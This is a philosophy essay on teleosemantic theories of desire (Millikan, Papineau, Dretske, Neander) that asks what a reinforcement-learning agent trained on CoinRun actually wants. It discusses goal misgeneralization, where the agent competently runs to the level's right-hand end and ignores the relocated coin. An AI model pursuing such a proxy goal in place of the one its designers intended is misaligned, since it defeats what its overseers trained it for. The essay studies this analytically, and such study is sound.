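# Teleosemantic accounts of desire and the content of goals learned in training

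## What it means for a trained system to want something

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about why a mental state has the content it has, for example why one state is a belief about rain and another a desire for water. On these theories, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history, specifically on what earlier states of the same kind did that explains why the kind survived. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed well-known versions in the 1980s, with animals and people in mind. The same question about content now arises when people ask what a trained AI system has been pursuing all along. Engineers train a system by rewarding some outcome many thousands of times, but the finished system may competently pursue a different outcome as soon as its surroundings change.

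In this debate, to want something is to have an internal state that some outcome would fulfil and that helps to bring outcomes about. Some philosophers would require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes Galen Strawson's theory, on which a creature without consciousness has no desires. But the most widely held view ties desire to action, and the teleosemantic accounts are a variant of it.

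### Satisfaction conditions and direction of fit

A desire has a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. Ordinary speech tends to hide this, because people say they want things such as tea or a coat rather than states of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She might possess a cup of tea soon without drinking it, possess one someday without drinking it, drink one soon, or drink one someday. Presumably only drinking one soon would give her what she wants. The condition can be more specific still, since Nora may protest if the tea is stale or laced with arsenic. Fulfilling a desire is also different from feeling satisfied, since Nora still gets what she wanted if she drinks the tea and finds it unsatisfying.

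Beliefs and desires can have the same content. Nora can believe that she is drinking tea, and she can desire that she drink tea. The two attitudes differ in what philosophers now call direction of fit, and Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his record, while the shopper, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) puts it, changes the contents of the basket. Similarly, a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire that doesn't match it is merely unsatisfied, and the remedy is to change the world. A representation that works like the detective's record is descriptive, and one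 that works like the shopping list is directive, a term that Millikan defines in terms of function.

The metaphor of direction of fit is harder to define. Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, gave counterexamples for both belief and desire. A driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Smith could reply that only a perception the driver trusts should dislodge a belief, but trusting a perception is itself a belief, so the definition would rely on the notion it was meant to explain. These objections count against direction of fit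 as a definition of belief and desire, but any theory of desire still has to account for the difference it describes. Even a perfect definition would establish only that a goal is to be met by changing the world, without specifying which change.

### Why effects alone cannot fix what a desire is for

In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) rejects the simplest proposal, that a desire is for whatever it brings about. His argument, in the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, starts from functionalism, the view that mental states are internal causes between perception and behaviour. A functionalist can describe how a desire causes behaviour without mentioning what the desire is about. The obvious remedy is to include effects outside the head, and to identify the desire's object with the results of the behaviour.

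A desire has too many effects for its object to be whatever it causes. Nora's desire sends her to the kitchen, where the kettle boils, the window steams up, the electricity meter turns, the noise wakes her flatmate, and she drinks a cup of tea. On this proposal, Nora wanted tea or a steamed-up window or a higher bill or an irritated flatmate. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a statement built with "or" is a disjunction, and Papineau calls it "disjunctivitis". The proposal also implies that no desire could fail to be satisfied. If the kettle cracks and the only result is a wet floor, the wet floor joins the disjunction, so Nora has got what she wanted.

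Beliefs have the same problem, but with their causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a small fox causes Joan to believe there is a cat in front of her. If a belief is about whatever causes it, hers was about a cat or a small fox, so she made no mistake.

Counting only the usual effects does not help much, because some side effects are as regular as the goal, as when a kettle steams up the windows every time it boils water. Nor does a creature desire whatever it is disposed to bring about, since a woman with a stutter would then desire to stutter. On the usual refinement, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will lead to it. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and who may serve that way because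 of this belief, even though she does not want to double-fault. The refinement also takes the content of beliefs for granted, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to explain content without presupposing it.

Everyone can see that Nora wants the tea and puts up with the steam, but the causal story doesn't identify the fact about her and her surroundings that makes this true.

### Functions as selected effects

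Biologists similarly distinguish among the effects of organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat, but only pumping is its function. Likewise, noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't their function.

One explanation of the difference is historical. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and bred more often than others, and their offspring inherited the genes for such hearts. Pumping is therefore part of why hearts exist today. The thumping came along with the pumping but, as *Function and Teleology* points out, natural selection did not favour hearts for their sound. A silent heart that pumped would have spread just as well. Philosophers say that there was selection *of* noisy organs but selection *for* pumping.

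On the selected-effects account, a thing's function is the effect of earlier things of its kind that explains why the kind was favoured. In her 1991 definition for physiology, Karen Neander says that the function of an item in an organism is to do whatever items of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Millikan calls a function fixed by history in this way a "proper function".

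This definition allows for failure, which the causal account of desire could not do. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the example of a diseased heart that cannot pump. Pumping is still its function, because the function comes from what earlier hearts did, and so the heart is defective rather than merely different. Failure may even be the usual outcome. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg. Fertilization is still their function, because the rare successes explain why sperm exist.

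One rival to the selected-effects account is Robert Cummins's, which identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, whatever its history. On this view, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports that Paul Davies and Arno Wouters doubt whether biologists need a notion of malfunction. They may be right, but a theory of desire needs one, because people have desires that go unfulfilled and the theory has to say what those desires were for. Ema Sullivan-Bissett similarly argues that malfunction is essential to naturalistic theories of mind, whether or not biologists need it.

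Papineau solves the disjunction problem by applying the historical notion of purpose. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. States like Nora's persist because they led to drinking. Steamed-up windows did not help those states persist, so they are not part of the desire's content, and on the day the kettle cracks her desire does not fulfill its purpose.

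Papineau's account can cover a taste for tea, which is not an inherited adaptation, because he allows selection to take place within a single life, through learning. If a pigeon presses a bar and food appears, the pigeon presses more often, and it now does so in order to get food. If this kind of learning can give a state a purpose, the account may extend beyond animals to anything that repeated feedback has shaped.

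### Reinforcement learning and the CoinRun agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by scoring what it does, such as the moves it makes in a video game.

1. The program receives an observation, in this case the current picture on the screen as a grid of pixel values.
2. A neural network converts the observation into a probability for each available action, such as moving right or jumping, and the program picks an action according to those probabilities.
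3. The game advances by one step and returns a new picture together with a number, the reward. On most steps the reward may be zero.
4. After a stretch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the many numerical settings that determine its output. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable in similar situations, and actions that led to less become less probable.

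The rule that takes observations to probabilities of actions is the policy. Researchers write it π_θ(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, where θ stands for the weights. In the simplest version of the fourth step, each action taken during play changes the weights by

α × A × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | o).

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better or worse the later rewards were than the algorithm had estimated, and α is a small number that keeps each change small. The update makes the action more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Because A includes later rewards, a jump early in a level can get credit for a prize at the end.

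Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a refinement of this method called Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy. One of their training environments was CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent, the player that the network controls, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In every training level, however, the coin was at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

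The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. It still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The designers' intended goal was the coin, and reaching the right-hand end was a proxy goal, an outcome that accompanied the intended one throughout training but no longer reliably did so in the new levels.

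That description already assumes an answer to what the agent wanted, and there are at least four possible answers. If it wanted the coin, then a run that passes the coin and stops at the wall is a failure by the agent's own standard, like a diseased heart's failure to pump. If it wanted to reach the right-hand end, the same run is a complete success and fails only by the designers' standard. It may have wanted the reward, which drove every change to its weights, but that would be an odd thing for this network to want, because its only input is the picture on the screen and it never receives the reward value. Or it may have wanted nothing, and have been a large bundle of reactions to pixels, none of which has a satisfaction condition.

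A list of effects will not decide between these answers, because in each successful training run the agent moved right, reached the wall, touched the coin, ended the episode and triggered ten points. This is the disjunction problem again. The history of selection looks more promising, since only touching the coin triggered the reward, much as only pumping kept the heart's owner alive. But the comparison is inexact, because the heart's thumping never helped move blood, whereas heading for the right-hand end was how the agent got to the coin in every level it had played.

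## Millikan on desires and pushmi-pullyu representations

Ruth Millikan considers what earlier states of a kind did, and also which mechanisms use a state and what those mechanisms have to accomplish with it. The mechanism that makes a representation is its producer, and the mechanisms that act on it or reason with it are its consumers. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain that for Millikan the functions of the consumers matter most in fixing what a representation is about, so her theory is consumer-based. She set it out in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* and extended it in a 1995 paper to the simplest representations that animals have.

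### What makes a state directive

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) defines a directive representation as one whose proper function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. She compares it to a blueprint, which shows what is to be done. Desires are directive in this sense. For example, the function of Nora's desire for tea is to guide her planning and her muscles so that she drinks some.

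On Millikan's account, a belief describes the condition that its users rely on, whereas a desire directs its users to a result. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may help its owner keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, but it can do either properly only if there is an umbrella in the closet.

Millikan allows that the overwhelming majority of our desires may go unsatisfied. Some, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled, and others, like the desire that it rain tomorrow, are for things the desirer cannot bring about. Like the sperm in Papineau's example, desires can have a function that they rarely perform. The systems behind desire are supposed to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit their owner. Those desires are then supposed to move the owner to fulfil them, if circumstances inside and outside the owner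 are favourable. People have such systems because this whole process was completed often enough among their ancestors.

That explains how a familiar kind of desire can fail most of the time and still have a function. The desire to square the circle is harder to explain, because it has never been satisfied, so no past success can account for its function. Any entirely new desire raises the same difficulty.

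### Derived functions

Millikan's example of a new desire is the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Presumably no ancestor had it. If a state's function were what earlier states of exactly the same kind did, this desire would have no function, and on a theory that bases content on function, it would be a desire for nothing in particular.

Her solution starts from the chameleon, whose skin changes to match whatever the animal is sitting on. Suppose a chameleon settles on a surface with green and brown blotches unlike any that a chameleon has met before. Its skin pattern will be new, yet the pattern is plainly there to hide the animal. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reconstructs the reasoning from the 1984 book:

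1. The pigment mechanism has a relational function. Natural selection favoured it for producing a match between skin and background, whatever the background happens to be.
2. The surface under the chameleon makes that function specific. Here and now, the mechanism is supposed to produce this green and brown pattern.
3. By producing a match, the mechanism performs a further function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. The pattern inherits this further function from the mechanism that produced it.

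Millikan calls the inherited function a derived proper function. A pattern can have this function even if the mechanism did not produce it perfectly. Roloff stresses that the process only needs to have come close to how the mechanism worked when it succeeded in the past. If perfection were required, a badly matched skin would have no function to fail at, and there could be no false beliefs, because a belief-forming mechanism that worked exactly as it should would produce only true ones.

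A desire can likewise inherit from the mechanisms that formed it the function of helping to bring about its own fulfilment. But chameleon patterns all inherit the same function, whereas desires differ in what would fulfil them, so the theory must still explain what makes a particular desire a desire to climb Everest backward. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, explains this by a mapping rule, a systematic correspondence between representations and states of affairs. The standard illustration is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. If the dance points in a different direction, the bees fly in a correspondingly different direction. One rule covers all the dances, including those no bee has ever performed, and dancing got bees to nectar because that rule was followed.

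Desires also form a system. The desire to climb Everest backward differs in one component from the desire to climb it forward, and their satisfaction conditions differ correspondingly. The rule linking desires to their satisfaction conditions applies even to combinations that have never occurred, so it also covers desires that have never helped to satisfy themselves, such as Kingsbury's example of wanting it to stop raining. Ryder and colleagues make a similar point about movement. States of the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls the limbs, are supposed to produce corresponding limb positions, so a new state can have the function of producing a position that no ancestor ever adopted.

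But derivation has limits. A mechanism can pass on only functions it already has, and Roloff concedes that the first appearance of a trait has no function unless an already evolved mechanism produced it. The range of new contents also depends on how general the mechanism is. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that varying the parts of a bee dance will never produce a dance about communism. Roloff accepts this about bees but thinks human concept formation is much more flexible. It may include a mechanism that forms a concept of whatever a person has just come across, so that someone who hears about democracy for the first time forms a concept of it.

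Whether a trained system can want something that never occurred in its training therefore depends on what the training produced. A single routine for reaching a single outcome provides no rule to extend to new cases. But if training produced a mechanism that turns many different goal states into correspondingly different outcomes, a new goal state has a satisfaction condition the first time it occurs.

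### The hen's food call

Nora's belief represents where the tea is, and a separate state, her desire, directs her to drink it. Some simpler representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her clearest case is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food.

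When a hen calls her chicks to food, they run to her and eat. Millikan assumes that this is the only effect on chicks for which selection favoured the call. The call's function is then to bring the chicks to the food and so nourish them, which gives it a directive content, roughly "come here now and eat!" Because the call has only ever succeeded in this when there was food where the hen was, it also has a descriptive content, roughly "here's food now".

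Because these contents differ, the call can go wrong in different ways. If the hen calls by mistake where there is no food, the call is false, and chicks that run to her have followed only half of its directive because they cannot eat. If there is food but the chicks stay where they are, the call is true but they have not done what it directs.

Millikan thinks it reasonable to suppose that the hen's call leads directly to action, so that the chick goes wherever the hen finds food without first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should go. This is why she denies that the call is a description and an instruction joined by "and". A chick with two separate messages would need some way of combining them, and the call makes that unnecessary.

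Practical inference combines descriptive and directive states, as when someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes there. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive state only by combining it with facts. Millikan concludes that an animal must be capable of practical inference before it can use either. An animal with this capacity can store a fact it has no present use for, or keep a goal it does not yet know how to reach, and she expects both abilities to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu representations.

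She also applies the concept beyond simple animals. Human intentions are probably another example, because an intention to be in Paris on Friday both directs its owner to go there and represents where she will be, so that she can plan around it. The intention's directive and descriptive contents are the same, whereas those of the hen's call differ.

### Artiga's objection

Millikan's distinction between pushmi-pullyu states on the one hand and ordinary beliefs and desires on the other may not survive her own definitions. In 2014 Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argued that they turn every representation into a pushmi-pullyu one. In simplified form, the argument runs:

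1. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer, both of which have functions.
2. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce certain effects, and any explanation of how the consumer managed this in the past has to mention some condition in the world.
3. The representation describes that condition.
4. The representation directs the consumer to produce those effects.

It follows that every representation necessarily both describes and directs. Artiga thinks teleosemanticists should find this hard to accept, since most of them want to allow for pure beliefs and pure desires. The conclusion would also remove the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations, which was that they seemed a first step towards explaining how purely directive states arise.

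One could reply that the umbrella belief doesn't direct any action, because it can lead to many different ones depending on what its owner wants. Artiga answers with an example based on beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. He imagines that some beavers respond to a slap by hiding, others by running away and others by guarding the burrow. The slap still means danger, because danger is what made all these responses useful. But in saying this, the theorist has already picked out a set of relevant responses, and the slap is supposed to produce one of them. If a definite set of effects is enough for directive content, both the slap and the umbrella belief have it.

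Millikan later replied that Artiga's conclusions rest on misunderstandings, and that his summary omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument. The mapping rule seems to offer one way to develop this reply. Ryder and colleagues point out that beavers also need oxygen to flee, but a slap does not mean that there is oxygen, because the time and place of slaps vary with danger and not with the oxygen supply. So a representation need not describe every condition its consumer needs, and by the same reasoning it need not direct every effect its consumer produces. No rule leads from the umbrella belief alone to a particular outcome, because the outcome also depends on the owner's desires.

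The mapping rule gives less protection for desires. Nora's desire for tea can succeed only if she can get tea, and a desire for coffee only if she can get coffee, so here the condition does vary with the representation. Artiga could insist that Nora's desire describes tea as available. Millikan could answer that the function of the systems behind desire is to produce desires worth fulfilling, whether or not the means are available, so wanting tea when there is none in the house is unlucky but not mistaken.

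Another reply would keep pushmi-pullyu representations even if Artiga is right about Millikan's theory. They help to explain how simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and this reason for believing in them does not depend on any particular account of where content comes from. If Millikan's theory cannot accommodate them, that counts against the theory. On this reply, though, a signal is a pushmi-pullyu representation only if the organism cannot detach the descriptive part, such as "food there", and use it as a premise for some other conclusion. If the organism can do so, the signal is a conjunction of a description and a directive. Few if any human states meet this strict condition, and the states that do, in much simpler creatures, may be only borderline cases of representation.

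This dispute does not affect what a desire is for. If Artiga is right, Nora's desire also has descriptive content, but its directive content is still that she drink tea.

### The CoinRun agent as a reactive policy

To apply the theory to the CoinRun agent, we have to assume that reward training can give a network's states proper functions, which is disputed. We also have to assume that the network contains producers and consumers. These need not be separate components, since Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan allows them to overlap. The earlier layers might count as the producer, because they turn pixels into an internal pattern, and the later layers as the consumer, because they turn that pattern into action probabilities.

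The first case is a trained policy that is purely reactive, so that each picture leads straight to an action and no part of the network stores a goal. A pattern in the network varies with a location on the screen, and the later layers steer the agent towards that location. The pattern works much like the hen's call. In training, going to the location was rewarded only because there was a coin there, so the pattern means roughly "coin there, go there and touch it".

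The pattern would mean "coin there" even if it were a response to the wall beside the coin. The wall helped the earlier layers pick the right location, but the later layers needed a coin at that location, because reaching the wall earned no reward. Ryder and colleagues mention a similar case from Paul Pietroski, about a creature that responds to dawn light with a state that means, on Millikan's theory, "no predators this way". Peter Godfrey-Smith worries that in such cases the theory can assign contents that have little to do with what the producer can track. Millikan replies that representations often concern something other than what triggers them, as beliefs about the future do, and that Pietroski's case seems odd partly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs only to one of its parts. Similarly, "coin there" would be the content of a pattern in the CoinRun agent's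 network, and saying that the agent believes it would be a further step.

On this reading, an agent that runs to the wall when a test level has its coin elsewhere is like a chick that answers a mistaken call. The pattern is false because there is no coin at the location. The agent has carried out "go there" but cannot carry out the rest, so it has failed by the standard of its own representation as well as the designers'. This verdict assumes that the coin, not the wall, is the condition that explains past success, even though a rule that mentions the wall fits every training level just as well.

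A still simpler network might push the agent to the right regardless of what is on the screen, and use the picture only to decide when to jump. It could have states that mean something like "obstacle here, jump", but no state that varies with the location of the coin or the right-hand end, so a mapping rule would have nothing to connect with either. As Kingsbury notes, many things have functions without having content. The push to the right would have the function of reaching coins, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but the agent would want neither the coin nor the wall.

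Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generally ran past coins that were not in their usual place. This is evidence against the agent having an internal pattern that tracks the coin's position and controls where the agent goes. It does not show whether the agent was steering towards the wall or just moving right. On Millikan's theory, an agent steering towards the wall would have a false representation of a coin, while one just moving right would not represent a destination at all.

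### The CoinRun agent as a planner

Training might instead have produced a planner, with a model that predicts where each sequence of moves would lead, a separate goal state, and a search mechanism that looks for moves whose predicted outcome matches the goal. Searching this way amounts to practical inference, and the goal state would be a directive representation with the search mechanism as its consumer.

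Kingsbury's discussion of the desire for something sweet suggests how Millikan's theory would treat it. The desire led our ancestors to eat sweet things, and the sugar in them provided energy and helped our ancestors survive. But on Kingsbury's reading, the desire is for sweetness. The mechanisms that use it as a representation are the ones that draw inferences and cause behaviour, and they combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it. The digestive system depends on the sugar but does not use the desire as a representation. Someone who eats sugarless candy has therefore got what she wanted, and the fault lies with an environment in which sweet things no longer always contain sugar.

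The coin would play the part of the sugar. If the search mechanism looks for moves that end at the right-hand end of the level, then reaching that end is the goal's satisfaction condition, even though training preserved the goal because of the coin. This planner can run past a coin and still satisfy its goal. If the search mechanism looks for moves that end in touching the coin, then touching the coin is the satisfaction condition. The planner could still run to the wall if its model wrongly predicted that the coin would be there. Both planners would make the same run, but only the first would satisfy its goal, while the second would have acted on a false prediction about the coin's location. The reactive policy does not allow this distinction, because a single state serves as both its goal and its description of the level.

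The verdict that the planner wants the right-hand end is less secure than it looks. The planner and the reactive policy were both rewarded only for the coin, so the theory has to explain why that settles what the reactive policy's pattern means but not what the planner wants. Kingsbury answers by looking at how the consumers use the desire, which in the example means how they combine it with beliefs about sweetness. Jerry Fodor suspected Millikan of having "sneaked a look at the intentional object of the want" before deciding what its function was. Kingsbury replies that the function is to bring about a certain state of affairs, and that looking at what a person wants is only the easiest way for us to find out which one. That may clear the theory of circularity, but it is little help with a network, because we don't already know what the network wants. To conclude that the planner wants the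 right-hand end, one has to assume that the function of its search mechanism is to achieve whatever outcome the search tests for, rather than the outcome that was rewarded.

CoinRun creates another difficulty because it rewarded only one outcome. The planner's goal state may never have varied, in which case training included no different goals for a mapping rule to connect with different outcomes. A planner trained on many goals would fit the theory better. What it achieved would vary systematically with its goal state, which would help explain why training preserved the mechanism. A goal that never came up in training would then have a satisfaction condition for the same reason that the desire to climb Everest backward does.

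## Informational accounts: Dretske and Neander

On Millikan's theory, a pattern in the CoinRun network can mean "coin there" even if only the wall triggers it. Informational teleosemantics gives more weight to what triggers a state. It holds that a state's content depends on what the state was selected to carry information about or respond to. Fred Dretske developed an influential version in the 1980s, and Karen Neander later built a more detailed one for perception. Both mainly explain how states describe the world. Dretske added a separate account of desire, but Neander's theory does not cover desires.

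### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how reasons can explain behavior when nerves and muscles cause every movement. For example, Nora walks to the kitchen because she wants tea, but a complete account of how her nerves move her legs seems to make her reasons redundant.

Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat is the triggering cause, since it bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why someone wired the thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace, perhaps that an open door cools the house. Dretske's own example, in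 *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and the programming are its structuring causes. Dretske thinks that reasons are structuring causes, since what a state means can help to explain why it is connected to one movement rather than another.

The theory starts from indication, which is a reliable correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and in a dry region it also indicates a wet year. Indication cannot be mistaken, because a ring doesn't indicate growth that never took place. Representation can be mistaken, and for Dretske a state represents something when it has the function of indicating it. An engineer gives the thermostat's strip the function of indicating temperature. In an animal, learning can do the same:

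1. A light comes on in a rat's cage, and some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. The state does not yet make the rat do anything in particular.
2. The rat happens to press a bar while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing the bar in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough repetitions, the brain state causes the rat to press the bar.
4. The state gained this control because it indicated the light, so it now has the function of indicating the light, and therefore represents that the light is on.

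Dretske describes the third step as the recruitment of an indicator. Something similar happens when the CoinRun agent is trained, because updates after a reward work partly by strengthening the influence of internal patterns that were active at the time. If Dretske is right about rats, these patterns could also acquire indicating functions. That would not settle whether the network is an agent, a question for which Patrick Butlin has revised Dretske's conditions.

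### What the rat's state indicates

*Building Belief* (Stich 1990) describes how the cage might be wired. The experimenter closes a switch, which turns on the light and closes a second switch that connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's brain state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich finds it most natural to say that the state represents the light, but he doubts that Dretske's theory entitles us to say so.

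In CoinRun, the wall corresponds to the light and the coin to the food. Neither the light nor the wall produces the thing it appears with. An experimenter paired the light with the food, and a level generator placed the coin beside the wall. If a pattern in the network responded to the wall beside the coin, it indicated both throughout training.

Dretske's early work defined indication strictly. If N is the internal state and F is what it indicates, then P(F | N) = 1, so F is always present when N occurs. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2021) argues that this allows misrepresentation only after an animal leaves the environment it learned in, although real animals often make mistakes while learning. Dretske's later work seems to accept a weaker correlation, but then one state indicates many things to different degrees. The state that makes a bird peck may be correlated with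 houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well each of these predicts reward.

CoinRun's training levels met the strict requirement unusually well. But if the pattern N reliably picked out the right-hand end, then P(wall there | N) and P(coin there | N) were both 1, so even the strict definition doesn't distinguish the wall from the coin.

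Dretske had noticed a related problem in sea bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. Tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signals would match what its state had the function of indicating. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. An agent that learned to find coins by the wall in some levels and by their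 colour or shape in others would more plausibly represent coins, but CoinRun's training never required a second method.

### Neander's response functions

Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, bases a theory of sensory and perceptual representations on causes rather than correlations. Its main component is the response function, a function to respond to a particular cause by doing a particular thing. For example, dimming evening light causes many animals to produce melatonin, which makes them sleepy. Producing it then is more useful than producing it at random times, so natural selection can favour the response to dimming light as well as the sleepiness.

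In simplified form, a perceptual state R represents C if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured the perceptual system for producing R in response to C, and it was C itself that made the difference, not some property that happened to accompany it.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something nearer, such as the light reflected from C, it did so because this was a way of responding to C, and not the reverse.

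The second condition explains how we can see a cow and not just a pattern of light. The visual system responds to cows by responding to the light they reflect, not the other way round.

Neander also allows perceptual states to have content if they never occurred while selection was shaping the system. If similarities among a set of states are supposed to mirror similarities among the things they represent, a new state can get its content from its place in the set. This resembles Millikan's mapping rule. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that a state's place may not settle its content. They imagine five states that represent acceleration. History ties the first to zero, the second to anything up to 1 m/s² and the fifth to anything above 5 m/s², but the third and fourth have never occurred. Because Neander lets the scale be uneven, there are many ways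 to divide the remaining accelerations between the third and fourth states. The content of a network's pattern for a location that never came up in training might be just as indefinite.

The theory in *A Mark of the Mental* covers what perceptual systems register, including states that no one is aware of, such as those that track the orientation of edges. As Martinez points out in a review of the book, it does not cover the content of thoughts, beliefs or desires.

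### The frog and the fly

In a 1959 paper quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, Jerry Lettvin and his colleagues observed that a frog will leap at any small moving object but will "starve to death surrounded by food if it is not moving". When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system produces a state that makes it shoot out its tongue. On Millikan's consumer-based view, the state means roughly "frog food there". Some philosophers prefer "fly there". On Neander's view, it means something like "small, dark, moving thing there".

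The best reason for the consumer-based answer is that it explains why snapping benefited frogs. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, which it could do only when there was food to catch. The prey's small size and dark color did not nourish the frog, and neither did the light on its retina. The consumer-based answer also fits the thought that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at an inedible pellet.

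Neander's best reason for denying that a frog's visual system represents food is that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The system reacts to size, shade and movement, not to nutritional value, and selection favoured that reaction because things with those features were often edible. She supports this with research on toads, where scientists explain how toads catch prey by tracing how the brain extracts visible features from retinal signals. Saying that the visual system represents food would add something that this processing never extracts.

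On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. This leaves less room for error than one might expect, but frogs with certain kinds of brain damage still make errors when they snap at an experimenter's hand or even at their own limbs.

The consumer-based view has trouble with contents that are too specific. A fly might carry a disease, or a crow might be nearby, so the state should apparently mean "uninfected food there, and no crow". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if it received information about infections and crows, and it doesn't. This reply makes the frog's sensitivities relevant after all, and Neander could ask why they rule out "uninfected" but not "food". Millikan would presumably say that a small dark moving thing does carry information about food in a frog's usual surroundings.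 But if most flies there are healthy, such a thing seems to carry information about healthy food as well.

Both views also leave some questions about content open, even on their own terms. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga considers the neurons with which a dragonfly tracks its prey, and assumes for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. The needs of the consumer rule out the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye as the content, but they don't determine whether the neurons represent a mosquito, something nutritious or something small enough to catch, because all these properties help to explain the dragonfly's success. Martinez finds a similar problem in Neander's theory. What counts as the cause of a response can depend on the context, and in some contexts it is correct to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to their visible features. In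 those contexts, Neander's theory would give the content "bug".

Measuring information wouldn't close that gap. In a causal chain from a bug's features to light to a neuron, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(light; neuron) ≥ I(features; neuron),

where I is the amount of information that one carries about the other. A theory that went by the amount of information alone would never prefer the bug's features to the light they reflect.

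We can better predict what a frog will snap at in an unfamiliar pond if we know which features its visual system responds to, but we have to mention food to explain why frogs snap at anything. The frog's state can play a part in both the prediction and the explanation, which may be why the dispute has lasted so long.

### What the CoinRun agent detects

Pietroski argued for the first kind of explanation using imaginary creatures that, according to Millikan, represent the absence of predators. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the creatures like the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning, which keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley. If someone plants a red flag among the predators, the creatures will eagerly go to it. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.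 But Pietroski's reading predicts that the creatures will go to the flag.

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the coin away from the right-hand end. The agent still went to that end, and we can suppose for now that it was steering by the wall. If we also extend Neander's theory from evolved perception to trained networks, the pattern that guided the agent means "wall there", even though only the coin made going there worthwhile in training. The test levels did have a wall there, so the pattern was accurate, whereas on Millikan's theory it was false because the coin was not there.

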